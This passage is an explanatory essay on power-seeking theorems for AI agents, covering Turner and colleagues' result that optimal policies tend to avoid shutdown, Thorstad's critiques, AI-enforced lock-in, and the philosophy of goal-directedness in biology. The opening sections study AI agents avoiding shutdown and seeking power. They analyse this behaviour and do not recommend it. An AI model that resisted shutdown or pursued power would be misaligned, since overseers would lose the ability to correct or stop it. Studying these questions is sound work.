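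The first and third biases can conflict. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying and face the same choice again if she survives. The safe option leaves less to chance, but roulette allows more choices later. Suppose the game is shortened so that, if she survives, she chooses between two prizes and then stops. If the numbers for all four outcomes, including death, come from the same normal distribution, the safe plan has a 35 per cent chance of being the best of her three plans, and the two roulette plans have about 32 per cent each. Sia is therefore more likely to start with roulette, at 65 per cent, even though the safe plan is the most likely single plan.

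An online critic of the paper objected more generally that even if any two complete plans are equally likely to beat each other, nearly all of the best plans might still begin by improving technology. In a small version of the critic's example, Sia has 100 moves, each of which raises or lowers a number by 1, starting from 0. She can instead spend the first move on a tool that lets every later move change the number by 10. The tool raises the highest number she can reach from 100 to 990. If she wants the number to be as large as possible, or as near as possible to 500, she will start by getting the tool.

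This objection depends on whether Sia values similar outcomes similarly. Suppose she cares only about the final number, and how much she likes 500 is independent of how much she likes 499, as the third condition requires. Then the tool gives her no advantage, because she can finish on 100 different numbers with it and 101 without it. But for most aims that people can describe, similar outcomes have similar value. Someone who wants a reservoir to hold 500 units, for example, would be almost as happy with 499. The critic is right that agents with such aims can have a strong tendency to acquire better tools, which the calculation with random desires misses.

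These results give limited support to premise 2. Gallow points out that a plan to remove other agents would depend on how they responded, which may be hard to predict, so removing them might not leave less to chance. A world without other agents might also give Sia fewer choices to make.

### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved related theorems about agents that earn a reward in each state they visit. One action *tends* to be optimal compared with another if, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning those rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. Their first main result is that, under certain conditions, one action tends to be optimal compared with another if it leads to a region of states that contains a copy of the region the other leads to.

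They also prove a result about *absorbing* states, which an agent can never leave. Their main example is shutdown. Suppose an agent wants the highest long-run average reward and can reach ten states, including shutdown, and stay in any of them. Each state has a different reward. Shutting down is best only if shutdown has the highest reward, which is true for one in ten of the ways to assign those rewards to the states.

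Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown, but they can still settle in one state. In all of these reassignments, including the nine that favour staying active, the agent goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot in a room. It tends not to idle forever at the exact centre, because it could stop in many other places, but it may still pass through the centre. In the example with ten states, an observer who knows nothing about the rewards can predict that the agent will come to rest and probably avoid shutdown, but not where it will stop.

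"Power" in the title means an agent's average ability to achieve different goals. If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has 2/3, and one that can choose among ten has 10/11. But having more options doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of the reward functions. This can happen because power measures how good the best available result is on average, not how often an action is optimal.

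Some researchers have made future options an aim in themselves. One version is *empowerment*, which measures roughly how much an agent's actions influence what it can later observe. An agent that wanted only to keep as many options as possible would never take a prize in the waiting game, because taking one ends its choices. Unlike the wine's owner who never drinks the wine, this agent would be getting what it wanted by waiting.

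Keeping options open is hard to reconcile with premise 3. The manager builds a second spillway so that floods can't force her decisions, and she may then be able to choose among more water levels. The spillway reduces the number of futures that could happen against her will but increases the number she could bring about. An observer can predict which of these will occur only by knowing what she wants.

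*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) shows that different aims can also call for different kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the others equally likely. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it can rule out the disaster. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of success is 25 per cent instead of 11. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position agents are more likely to choose. Tarsney thinks it is easier to predict whether an agent will seek power when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would let it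 bring about almost any outcome it wanted.

### What counting reward functions can predict

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that we can infer little from such theorems about how AI systems will behave. Like Gallow, Thorstad distinguishes between what would help an agent and what it will pursue. Money would help most people, but most of them wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument that AI systems will take permanent control away from humanity has to show that they would pursue power to that extreme, not just that they would find it useful.

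In one objection, Thorstad supposes that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. In the ten-state example, replacing the one shutdown state with 91 dream states gives 100 states in which the agent can stay, and the best one is in Dreamland in 91 per cent of the reassignments. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers can solve the problem of agents that resist shutdown by adding harmless states of this kind.

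Defenders of the theorem can reasonably reply that a sensible agent would see that the dream states are much alike and would value them about equally. But this reply gives up the method of counting reassignments, which also produced the result about shutdown. The count depends on how finely the modeler divides the world into states, and the theorem does not determine the right division.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Swapping these two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he was close to being one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, far more of the rearrangements would lead him to commit a crime, but the old lady is in no more danger. To predict what an AI system will do, we need evidence about the goals its training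 gives it. This objection doesn't affect the mathematics, and training may still often produce goals for which power is useful.

### Values that last and worlds that last

The largest-scale form of pre-stabilisation would be *lock-in*, in which some feature of civilisation, such as its values or institutions, becomes stable for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) would make lock-in feasible. They say AI-run institutions could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They identify foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social change as past sources of instability, each of which advanced AI might remove. For example, a digital mind need not age.

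Digital storage is a simple case of damping. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1 per cent chance each year of getting a particular binary digit wrong, and a machine compares the copies once a year and restores the majority version. With three copies, the chance of restoring the wrong digit is about 0.03 per cent a year. With nine copies, it is about one in 80 million. The machine doesn't need to predict which copy will fail, just as the manager didn't need to predict the shocks to her reservoir.

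A common objection to trying to shape the distant future is that the effects of what we do now will eventually "wash out". The philosopher William MacAskill responds to it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). Forethought's summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists several ways in which present events could have extremely lasting effects, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space. MacAskill isn't very confident that these developments will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for. He also expects disruption from new inventions to end once civilisation has made all the major ones.

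Lock-in could happen in stages. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses "lock-in escape velocity" for the possibility that a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. For example, a world government that was secure for a few decades could use them to find ways of staying in power for centuries. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first decade. If the risk stays the same every decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 0.003 per cent. Under any constant risk above zero, its chance of lasting forever is zero. If the risk instead halves every decade, that chance is about 81 per cent, but the regime would have to keep halving its risk every decade, and no one knows whether any institution could do that.

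Even perfect lock-in of values wouldn't stop the world from changing. An institution could permanently adopt the mathematician's aim of a new theorem every year, and its knowledge would keep growing. One that permanently aimed to protect a wild river would have to let the river flood and change course. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's claim is true, we could know what an institution will be trying to do in a million years. We would also need to know whether its values favour a particular state before we could predict what its world will look like.

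Rival agents make lock-in harder because, unlike a flood, they can respond to a planned defence by acting before it is finished or finding a way around it. A reader of MacAskill's summary objects that actors who lock themselves in will lose to those who can still change. This is a serious problem for any agent that still has competitors. It would matter less if one agent had already won, or if defence became permanently easier than attack, a possibility MacAskill also discusses. Tarsney similarly expects that we can predict much less about agents' behaviour from the usefulness of power when none of them can hope to dominate.

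Rivals can even produce a steady state that none of them wants. Suppose a reservoir would stand at 10 units if left alone, but one agent wants it at 0 and another wants it at 20. Each minimises the squared distance between the water level and its target, plus the square of its own effort. In equilibrium, the first agent pushes the level down by 10 and the second pushes it up by 10, each responding optimally to the other. Their efforts cancel, so the water stays at 10.

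## Goal-directedness and the objections to teleology in biology

Even if the water stays steady at 10 units, an observer would be wrong to say that either rival pushes in order to keep it there. Biologists have argued for well over a century about when "in order to" explanations are legitimate. Their problem is harder than the observer's because the rivals could say what they want, which a kidney or an embryo can't do. The debate has produced the standard objections to teleology and the main attempts to define what having a goal means.

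### Five complaints

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in February 2026, lists five complaints about teleological explanations in biology. Critics say these explanations assume a special life force, let later events cause earlier ones, conflict with mechanistic explanation, attribute minds to things that have none, and can't be tested. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr identified the first four, and Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff added the fifth in 1995. Mayr thought careful biologists could answer the complaints, and his *The Idea of Teleology* (1992) contains several of the answers.

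Some biologists and philosophers did believe in a life force, such as Hans Driesch's "entelechy" or Henri Bergson's "élan vital". Mayr accepts the complaint against them, but not against a Darwinian who says that a turtle swims ashore in order to lay her eggs. A homing torpedo also seeks its target without a life force, and the reservoir manager's planning doesn't require one.

Backwards causation is a more serious worry. If the manager lowers the water in March to make room for snowmelt in May, the cause seems to come two months after its effect. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, gives the usual answer for beings with minds. When someone exercises for the sake of her health, the cause is her present mental representation of that health, together with her other beliefs and desires, rather than her future health itself. In the same way, the manager opens the gates in March because of a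 forecast she read in February. If the forecast were wrong and no melt came, she would still have opened the gates just as far and for the same reason, so the melt can't have caused the release.

Unlimited foresight involves no more backward causation than a plan for tomorrow. A reservoir manager solves the Bellman equation backward from the last period, so the value she assigns to water levels a century from now affects how much she releases today. This can make causes seem to run backward, but only the calculation runs in that order. She does all of it today, using her current model and present estimates. Looking further ahead only adds more of these estimates.

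This answer also limits what the end state can explain. If the reservoir settles at 15 units, that level doesn't explain any of the earlier dredging. The manager's plan does, and it would do so equally well if an earthquake had emptied the reservoir the following week.

Mayr derived the complaint about mechanisms from the complaints about life forces and backwards causation, so it loses its basis once those are answered. Robert Boyle had already argued in the seventeenth century that a biologist could explain the same thing both mechanically and by its purpose, and he read William Harvey's work on the circulation of the blood in this way. In the manager's case, forming a plan is one step in the mechanism that opens the gates.

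Attributing a mind to an agent that has one is not a mistake, but someone still has to show that the agent plans, because simple rules can produce behaviour that looks like planning. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes *Portia* spiders, which make detours around obstacles to reach their prey. A spider seems to scan the ground before it sets off, and then follows a route on which it loses sight of the prey. Experiments showed that it doesn't plan the route. At each moment it chooses a direction by whether it can see horizontal lines, which is enough to lead it along the most direct path.

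Those experiments also answer the complaint about testing. To test whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of a reward, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed making the reward unattractive and seeing whether the rat keeps pressing. If it does, the pressing is only a habit. Dickinson also required the rat to learn when a different action starts to produce the reward, which Okasha considers too strict. We could test the manager similarly by giving her a forecast of very little snow. If she still lowers the water as far as usual, she is following a routine rather than preparing for the melt.

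If an agent really plans, then, none of the five complaints rules out explaining its actions by what it plans for. They have more force against claims about things with no evident planner, such as evolution.

### A cat at an empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, seemingly waiting to catch a mouse, but no mouse comes out. Since the catch never happens, it can't explain the crouching. Okasha gives the similar case of a salmon that swims toward the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up.

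The behaviour also does not show what the missing goal is. A cat crouching in front of a hole could be waiting for a bird, or it could have any of indefinitely many other goals. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

Both problems arise for definitions of a goal that refer only to behaviour. Many philosophers wanted such a definition because it would cover animals, machines and embryos without assuming that they have minds. Neither problem arises for an agent that represents its goal. If the manager makes room for a flood that never comes, she still had a forecast, and its content determines which goal she had.

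They could reply that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) finds that the most obvious versions of this reply either have counterexamples or are uninformative. A cat with a bad leg may be waiting for a mouse even though it wouldn't have chased one. We could say that it would have chased the mouse if nothing had stopped it from pursuing its goal, but "goal" is the word we were trying to define. Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define fragility by what a glass would do if someone dropped it, since careful packing can save a fragile glass. Many concluded that fragility is a real property of the glass, and Tugby explores the idea that having a goal is a similar kind of real property.

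### Feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of *negative feedback*, in which a system measures its distance from a target and acts to reduce it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called purposeful behaviour under this kind of control "teleological". They thought teleology had a bad name mainly because people took it to imply a cause that comes after its effect, and they dropped that implication.

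A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in their sense. A clock doesn't, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed toward a final condition. A marble rolling down the side of a bowl doesn't qualify either, because they required a purposeful object to supply the energy for its own actions.

Rosenblueth and colleagues included prediction in their account of feedback. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's, and they called this second-order prediction. Feedback can therefore also describe a far-sighted agent. The manager who builds a spillway for a flood fifty years away is correcting an error that she predicts, although the flood has not yet produced one.

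Failure is harder for them to explain. Suppose a machine measures its distance from a target and moves toward the target by 2.2 times that distance. If it starts 10 units to the left, it lands 12 units to the right, then 14.4 to the left, and keeps getting further away. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such a machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings wider and wider as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

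The patient clearly has a goal, but Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that the feedback in cases like these becomes positive, and their definition of teleological behaviour requires negative feedback. We can still say that the patient wants to drink and that the machine's designers wanted it to hit the target, but then desire rather than feedback determines the goal. Scheffler's cat raises the same difficulty, because an absent mouse can't send signals.

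### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel defined goals by broader patterns of behaviour. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates, within limits, for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Nagel's main example is the water content of the blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove more water when there is too much, and the muscles release more into the blood when there is too little. Flint's "optimizing systems", which return to a small set of target configurations despite disturbances, have both properties by definition.

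Unfortunately, so does a marble in a bowl. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if someone pushes it. Nagel tried to exclude such cases with the further condition that the variables governing the system must be independent of each other. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tests several versions of this condition and finds a problem with each:

- If the condition is that at least two independent variables affect the system, it excludes a simple pendulum. But it admits one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature.
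- If two independent forces must bring the system back, a pendulum with a steel weight and a magnet underneath qualifies, because both gravity and the magnet pull it to the centre.
- If those forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the amount of water and not to each other.
- If the forces that disturb the system must be independent of those that restore it, the condition excludes nearly every system with a goal, since matching disturbances is what such systems do.

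Nagel's last version allows disturbance and correction to match, as long as the match depends on how the system is built. If someone disconnects the governor of a steam engine, it no longer corrects the engine's speed. But a marble also no longer returns to the bottom of a bowl if someone breaks the bowl, so the marble again counts as goal-directed.

Malfunctions are also a problem for this definition. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a faulty sensor and keeps the room at 30. Its behaviour is persistent and plastic with respect to 30 degrees, so by this definition it is working perfectly toward a goal of 30. Bedau concludes that such definitions fail because they leave out value, and we can't say what a system's goal is without some notion of what is good.

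In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) accepts the permissive result instead. She argues that an observer can attribute a goal to any process that takes many starting states to a few final ones, and that whether a process does this depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. In her example, a gas fills two chambers with a small door between them. An imaginary demon opens the door only for molecules moving to the left, until the right chamber is empty. With ten molecules, 1,024 possible arrangements between the chambers have become one, and shrinking appears to be the gas's goal. But the demon has to record where each molecule started. If we count the demon's memory as part of the system, the system still has 1,024 possible states.

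Premise 3 of the argument from foresight faces the same difficulty, because holding the water level steady only moves the uncertainty to the gates. On Samengo's view, an observer who watched only the water could attribute a goal to it, but one who also watched the gates and the weather might see no narrowing.

### Programs and end points

Mayr thought that much of the confusion came from using the Greek word *telos* for both a goal and an end point. A rainstorm has an end point, but stopping isn't its goal. He called processes that reach an end simply by following natural laws *teleomatic*, and those that a program guides to an end *teleonomic*. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh had introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 to describe goal-directed systems without appealing to final causes. Mayr put purposive behaviour, in which an animal represents a goal and acts to reach it, in a separate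 category.

A marble in a bowl is teleomatic in Mayr's sense, and the manager's planning is purposive. Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that leads a process toward a given end. A thermostat's setting and a missile's guidance system fit this definition. Mayr thought an embryo's DNA does too, because the fertilised egg contains instructions for building the adult. The program exists before the process begins, so no future state has to cause it. A program can also exist when its goal doesn't, which explains how the salmon can head for a stream that has dried up.

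Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal. He also pointed out that we can't see an animal's program, so we must recognise goals in some other way. Okasha replies that how we recognise a goal and what makes something a goal are different questions. He raises another objection to Mayr, that DNA isn't much like a program. Which genes are active often depends on conditions around the cell, so genes react to events as well as directing them.

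Mayr's distinction between goals and end points still holds despite this objection. If a far-sighted agent's world comes to rest, the final state may be the agent's goal, or it may be only an end point, like the end of a rainstorm.

### Selection and self-maintenance

Many philosophers explain biological purposes by natural selection. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. According to *selected-effect* accounts, its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why animals have hearts today. The explanation refers to past pumping, so it doesn't require a cause that comes after its effect.

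These accounts explain well how something can have a purpose it fails to achieve. Scheffler's cat crouches because crouching helped its ancestors catch prey, whether or not there is a mouse in the hole. The philosopher Ruth Millikan points out that most sperm never fertilise an egg, although that is what sperm are for.

A behaviour's function isn't always its goal. Some plankton move up and down in the water during the day, and the philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to stay in constant light, since they also follow artificial lights. He thought the function of this behaviour was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks it more likely helps them avoid predators. Either way, the plankton follow the light, and natural selection favoured this because constant light goes along with some other benefit.

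A marble has no selected function, and a thermostat or a missile has one only because its designers chose its parts for what they do. The account fits an embryo's development well. It fits the manager less well, because her ancestors did not leave more children by building spillways. Garson and others have extended the account to traits that persist within a lifetime because of what they do, such as a habit that a person keeps because it works. But the manager may plan a spillway that nobody has built before, so the plan has no past successes that could explain it.

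*Organisational* accounts explain function by what a part does now instead of by its history. The heart keeps the body alive, and the body supplies the heart with the oxygen it needs to survive. A part's function is to do what the rest of the organism needs in order to maintain itself and that part. An embryo and the manager's own body maintain themselves in this way, but a marble, a thermostat and a missile do not, and the missile destroys itself when it hits its target. García-Valdecasas (2021) objects that *autocatalysis*, a lifeless chemical process in which a reaction produces a substance that speeds up the same reaction, also meets the defining conditions of self-maintenance but has no purpose.

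Barandiaran and Rama extend the organisational approach from bodies to behaviour. Like organs, habits can support one another and keep themselves going. Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as *transient attractors*, which shape what an animal does for a while and then give way to others. On their view, purposeful behaviour has to begin in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances along the way, and end in a way that makes sense. For example, the animal may recognise that it has succeeded and move on, or give up because the goal no longer fits with its other goals.

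Butterfield's definition rules out giving up in this way, because it requires an individual that reaches its goal to stay there forever. On Barandiaran and Rama's definition, a cat that caught a mouse and never moved again would be showing a fault. An agent with transient goals can always be moving toward some end state without ever having a final one.

### Guidance from outside

In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea (2023) look for the source of goals outside the system that has them. They explain that a system has a goal when a larger structure around it, which they call a *field*, guides it back on course. For example, a sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field. The field can guide the turtle wherever it wanders, so the turtle's behaviour is persistent and plastic. Similarly, dung beetles use the Milky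 Way to roll their balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line. When researchers fitted the beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way.

The account suits embryos especially well. Each cell lies within a much larger pattern of chemical signals that guides what it becomes. Experiments by the biologist Michael Levin suggest that electrical patterns matter too. After researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and altered the electrical signals in what remained, the worm could grow a head at each end. When they cut off both heads, it grew two again, although its genes had not changed.

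Babcock and McShea accept that a ball in a bowl has a goal, with the bowl as its field, but only to a minimal degree because the system is so simple. They also count a person's wants and intentions as fields. They answer the objection that almost anything could then be a field by replying that almost anything can be a mechanism, and people still use that concept. This is a fair defence of the word "field", but it does little to identify which systems have goals, because the account includes even rainwater running down a bank into a lake.

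García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, argues that field theory misses an important difference between *terminal* and *targeted* processes. Terminal processes run toward thermodynamic equilibrium, as when a hot stone cools. Targeted processes use the same physical tendencies to stay away from equilibrium, as living things do when they turn food into heat and tissue. An animal whose body has reached equilibrium with its surroundings is dead, so an observer who took a living thing's final resting state to be its goal would be wrong.

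### Models that look ahead

The *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, treats a system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as though it were predicting what it will observe. Such a system acts to keep a quantity called free energy low:

F = −ln P(o) + D

P(o) is the probability that the system's model assigned to what it just observed, so the first term is large when the observation is surprising. D is zero if the system's beliefs are the ones it should hold after that observation, and positive otherwise.

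Suppose the manager's model gives a 20 per cent chance of heavy snow upstream. The river is 90 per cent likely to rise today if there is heavy snow, and 10 per cent likely if there isn't, so the model gives a 26 per cent chance of a rise. If the river does rise, the first term is about 1.35. If she doesn't change her mind about the snow, D is about 0.52 and F is about 1.86. If she raises the chance of heavy snow to 69 per cent, as she should, D falls to zero and F to 1.35. To lower F further, she would have to act so that what she observes next is closer to what her model predicts.

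Researchers can describe a cooling cup of tea in similar terms, so the principle alone doesn't separate agents from everything else. Some of its proponents therefore add a condition called *temporal depth*, which a system meets if its model covers the future results of its own possible actions, including the ones it won't take. The system can then compare those actions by their *expected* free energy, which is roughly the loss expected from each action minus the information expected from it. Suppose that releasing water now has an expected loss of 3 and gives the manager no information, while first sending someone to measure the snow has an expected loss of 3.5 and provides information worth 1. The expected free energies are 3 and 2.5, so she should have the snow measured first.

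Tea and marbles lack temporal depth, and the proponents say evolution does too. A thermostat responds to the present temperature, whereas an animal that looks for shade before it gets too hot seems to use a model of what will happen if it stays in the sun. The agent in premise 1 is the extreme case because it can plan to any future date.

This condition comes closest to separating planners from everything else, but it has to concern a model that the system actually contains. Otherwise, any system we could describe as though it compared future actions would count as a planner, including the *Portia* spider. Temporal depth also doesn't determine what an agent plans for, so an agent with any amount of it may aim at a resting state, a cycle or endless growth.

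The table applies each account to the same five cases.

| Account | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | Guided missile | Embryo | Reservoir manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No goal | Goal | Goal | Goal, where feedback corrects its growth | Goal |
| Persistence and plasticity | Goal, unless a further condition excludes it | Goal | Goal | Goal | Goal, if she perseveres |
| Mayr's division | Merely runs to an end | Program-guided | Program-guided | Program-guided | Purposive |
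| Selected effects | No function | Function from its designers | Function from its designers | Function from natural selection | Function for her abilities, but not for each new plan |
| Self-maintenance | No function | No function of its own | No function of its own | Function | Function |
| Field theory | Minimal goal | Goal, if the room guides the heater | Goal | Goal | Goal, with her wants as the field |
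| Temporal depth | No planning | No planning | Planning only if it compares its own possible actions | No planning | Planning |

### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology report facts, express a human bias, or are useful without being literally true. He sees reasons to doubt that they report facts. Biologists don't often use the term "goal-directed", although they use "function" all the time. The processes philosophers call goal-directed also work in very different ways. Someone who found out how a tadpole becomes a frog would learn nothing about how a salamander regrows a leg or how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that people from an early age see purposes where there are none. Perhaps these processes have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone trying to do something.

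Even if they do, talk of goals may be useful. Biologists sometimes say a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. This can be a quick way of describing how the behaviour helps her leave more descendants, whatever she knows. According to Garson, Kant similarly thought that the idea of purpose could guide biologists toward good hypotheses but couldn't be part of the hypotheses themselves.

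Okasha thinks that if goals are real, what they have in common must lie inside the system, not in its behaviour. His best candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. For example, a system might compare this inner state with its actual state and act to reduce the difference. This account explains how the cat can have a goal when there is no mouse, and why people who keep changing their minds have goals even though they aren't persistent. The account doesn't clearly cover embryos, because a tadpole's genes would have to represent the adult frog.

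This proposal uses representation to explain function, but philosophers often explain what makes a representation wrong by saying that it has failed to perform its function. Garson points out that combining the two explanations is circular. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain every purpose in nature through representation. It matters less for the argument from foresight, since premise 1 already describes an agent that represents the future.

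The ethologist David McFarland went much further, arguing that even human behaviour has no real goals and that natural selection has given us the illusion that it does. If he is right, there are no agents for the argument from foresight to apply to. But Okasha reports that McFarland's reason seems to have been a general disbelief in mental representations, which most scientists who study the mind don't share.

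### End states without goals, and goals without end states

A system can reach an end state that isn't its goal. The marble stops at the bottom of the bowl, and Bellman's miner ends up with a broken machine he never wanted. A system can also have a goal it never reaches, as do the cat, the salmon, and the agent that never gets a reward because it keeps waiting for a better one. We therefore can't infer that an agent wanted a world to settle where it did, or that no agent has a goal in a world that keeps changing.

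To learn about a system's goals, an observer has to look at what its behaviour depends on. Suppose two reservoirs have stood at 15 units for years. One has no operator, only a spillway at that height, and a manager runs the other. Both soon return to 15 after a storm, so their gauge records may look much the same. Then forecasters announce that an exceptional melt will arrive in six weeks. The first reservoir stays at 15 until the water comes, but the manager lowers hers to 8 while the river is still calm. The observer learns more about her goal from this change than from all the years she kept the water at 15. It still isn't proof that she plans, because an automatic gate connected to the weather service could do the same by following a simple rule.

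## Evolution, the biosphere and history as systems said to have an end

An observer can give a reservoir manager a forecast and see whether she lowers the water, but evolution, the biosphere and human history have nobody to receive one. People have still claimed that each is heading toward an end, and a few have said the same of the whole universe. Their critics have tried to explain why such large systems can look directed when nobody directs them.

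### Evolution and the Omega Point

*Orthogenesis* is the idea that an inner tendency makes lineages evolve in a fixed direction, whether or not the changes help the animals. Its supporters pointed to the Irish elk, an extinct deer with antlers more than three metres across, and suggested that the antlers had kept getting larger over generations until they caused the species to die out. Some supporters attributed the tendency to a spiritual force, others to biology alone.

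Most biologists gave up orthogenesis in the 1930s and 1940s, when they combined genetics with Darwin's theory. Mutations occur whether or not they are useful, and natural selection favours the ones that help at the time. If large antlers win a deer more mates, selection can enlarge them for thousands of generations. It stops when larger antlers do more harm than good, so a long trend doesn't show that the lineage was evolving toward a fixed end.

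Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, made the best-known claim that evolution has an end. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, he argued that nothing wholly new ever appears, so even molecules must have a rudimentary consciousness. In his view, evolution concentrates this consciousness in nervous systems and brains, and will finally unite all minds in a supreme consciousness, the *Omega Point*. *The significance of Teilhard de Chardin* describes this end as the whole human race acknowledging Christ as king. It also reports the commentator Père Rabut's view that Teilhard probably had this vision as a boy and did not derive it from his scientific work.

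The biologist Medawar reviewed Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man* in 1961, under the same title, and called most of the book nonsense. His main scientific objection was that no evidence shows that evolution has a main track. Teilhard left out plants because they have no nervous systems, and said little about insects. Medawar joked that, on this account, the trend toward bigger brains occurs in every line of evolution "except only in those in which it does not occur". Someone who cared about flight could use the same reasoning to treat birds as the goal of evolution.

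Medawar accepted that evolution often produces more highly organised creatures. A fertilised human egg, for example, contains more complicated genetic instructions than a bacterium. He also suggested that genetic material may tend to produce variants that are more elaborate than organisms need at the time. That tendency would produce a trend toward complexity, but it gives us no reason to expect the trend to culminate in anything.

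The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that a trend towards greater complexity needs no upward push. He compared it to a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunkard always ends up in the gutter, because the wall stops him going far the other way. Similarly, life began close to the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so it could only spread upward.

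As a simple model of this, suppose 1,000 lineages start at complexity 0, the lowest possible level. At each step, a lineage is equally likely to move up or down by one, except that a lineage at 0 stays there instead of moving down. After 100 steps, the average complexity is about 7.5, and the most complex lineage is probably above 30. After 10,000 steps, the average is about 79. But the most likely level for any one lineage is still 0, just as bacteria are still the most numerous organisms on Earth. If something were pushing lineages upward, those that started far above the minimum would also tend to rise, but in this model a lineage that starts at 200 is as likely to be lower as higher after 100 steps.

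Gould also thought that the details of evolution depend heavily on chance. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined replaying the history of life from the time of the Burgess Shale, a fossil deposit about 500 million years old. He expected each replay to turn out differently and almost never to produce anything like human beings.

Simon Conway Morris, who had studied many of these fossils, disagreed. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected cases of *convergence*, in which separate lineages evolve similar features, such as the eyes with a lens and a retina found in both octopuses and vertebrates. He argued that only a limited number of designs work well, so they would evolve again by other routes, and that something like human intelligence was almost inevitable.

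Convergence shows that an outcome can be likely even if every route to it is unlikely. If there are a million equally likely histories and half of them produce eyes, each history has a chance of one in a million, but eyes have a chance of one in two. The physicist Tipler (2007) reports in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* that the biologist Francisco Ayala put the chance of intelligence evolving on an Earthlike planet with single-celled life below one in 10^1,000,000. If this estimate comes from multiplying the chances of the steps that led to humans, it is the probability of our route, and the probability of intelligence could be much higher.

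Conway Morris's case for convergence is strong for eyes, which evolved many times, but weaker for human-like intelligence, which we know of in only one species. Even frequent convergence wouldn't give evolution a single end, because it leads to many different designs and lineages can later lose them, as blind cavefish lost the sight their ancestors had.

### Gaia and Daisyworld

In the 1970s, James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the *Gaia hypothesis*, that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. The hypothesis describes an ongoing condition rather than a final state, but that condition still seems to need someone to maintain it. In the early 1980s, the biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected that organisms can't plan the climate. A microbe doesn't release a gas because the planet will need it in a million years. Planets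 also don't compete or have offspring, as they would have to for natural selection to favor well-regulated ones.

Lovelock answered with a model of an imaginary planet called Daisyworld. *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) sets out the model's equations. The planet has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, and its only plants are black and white daisies. The fraction of sunlight a surface reflects is its *albedo*, which is 0.75 for white daisies, 0.5 for bare ground and 0.25 for black daisies. The planet is cooler when white daisies cover more of it.

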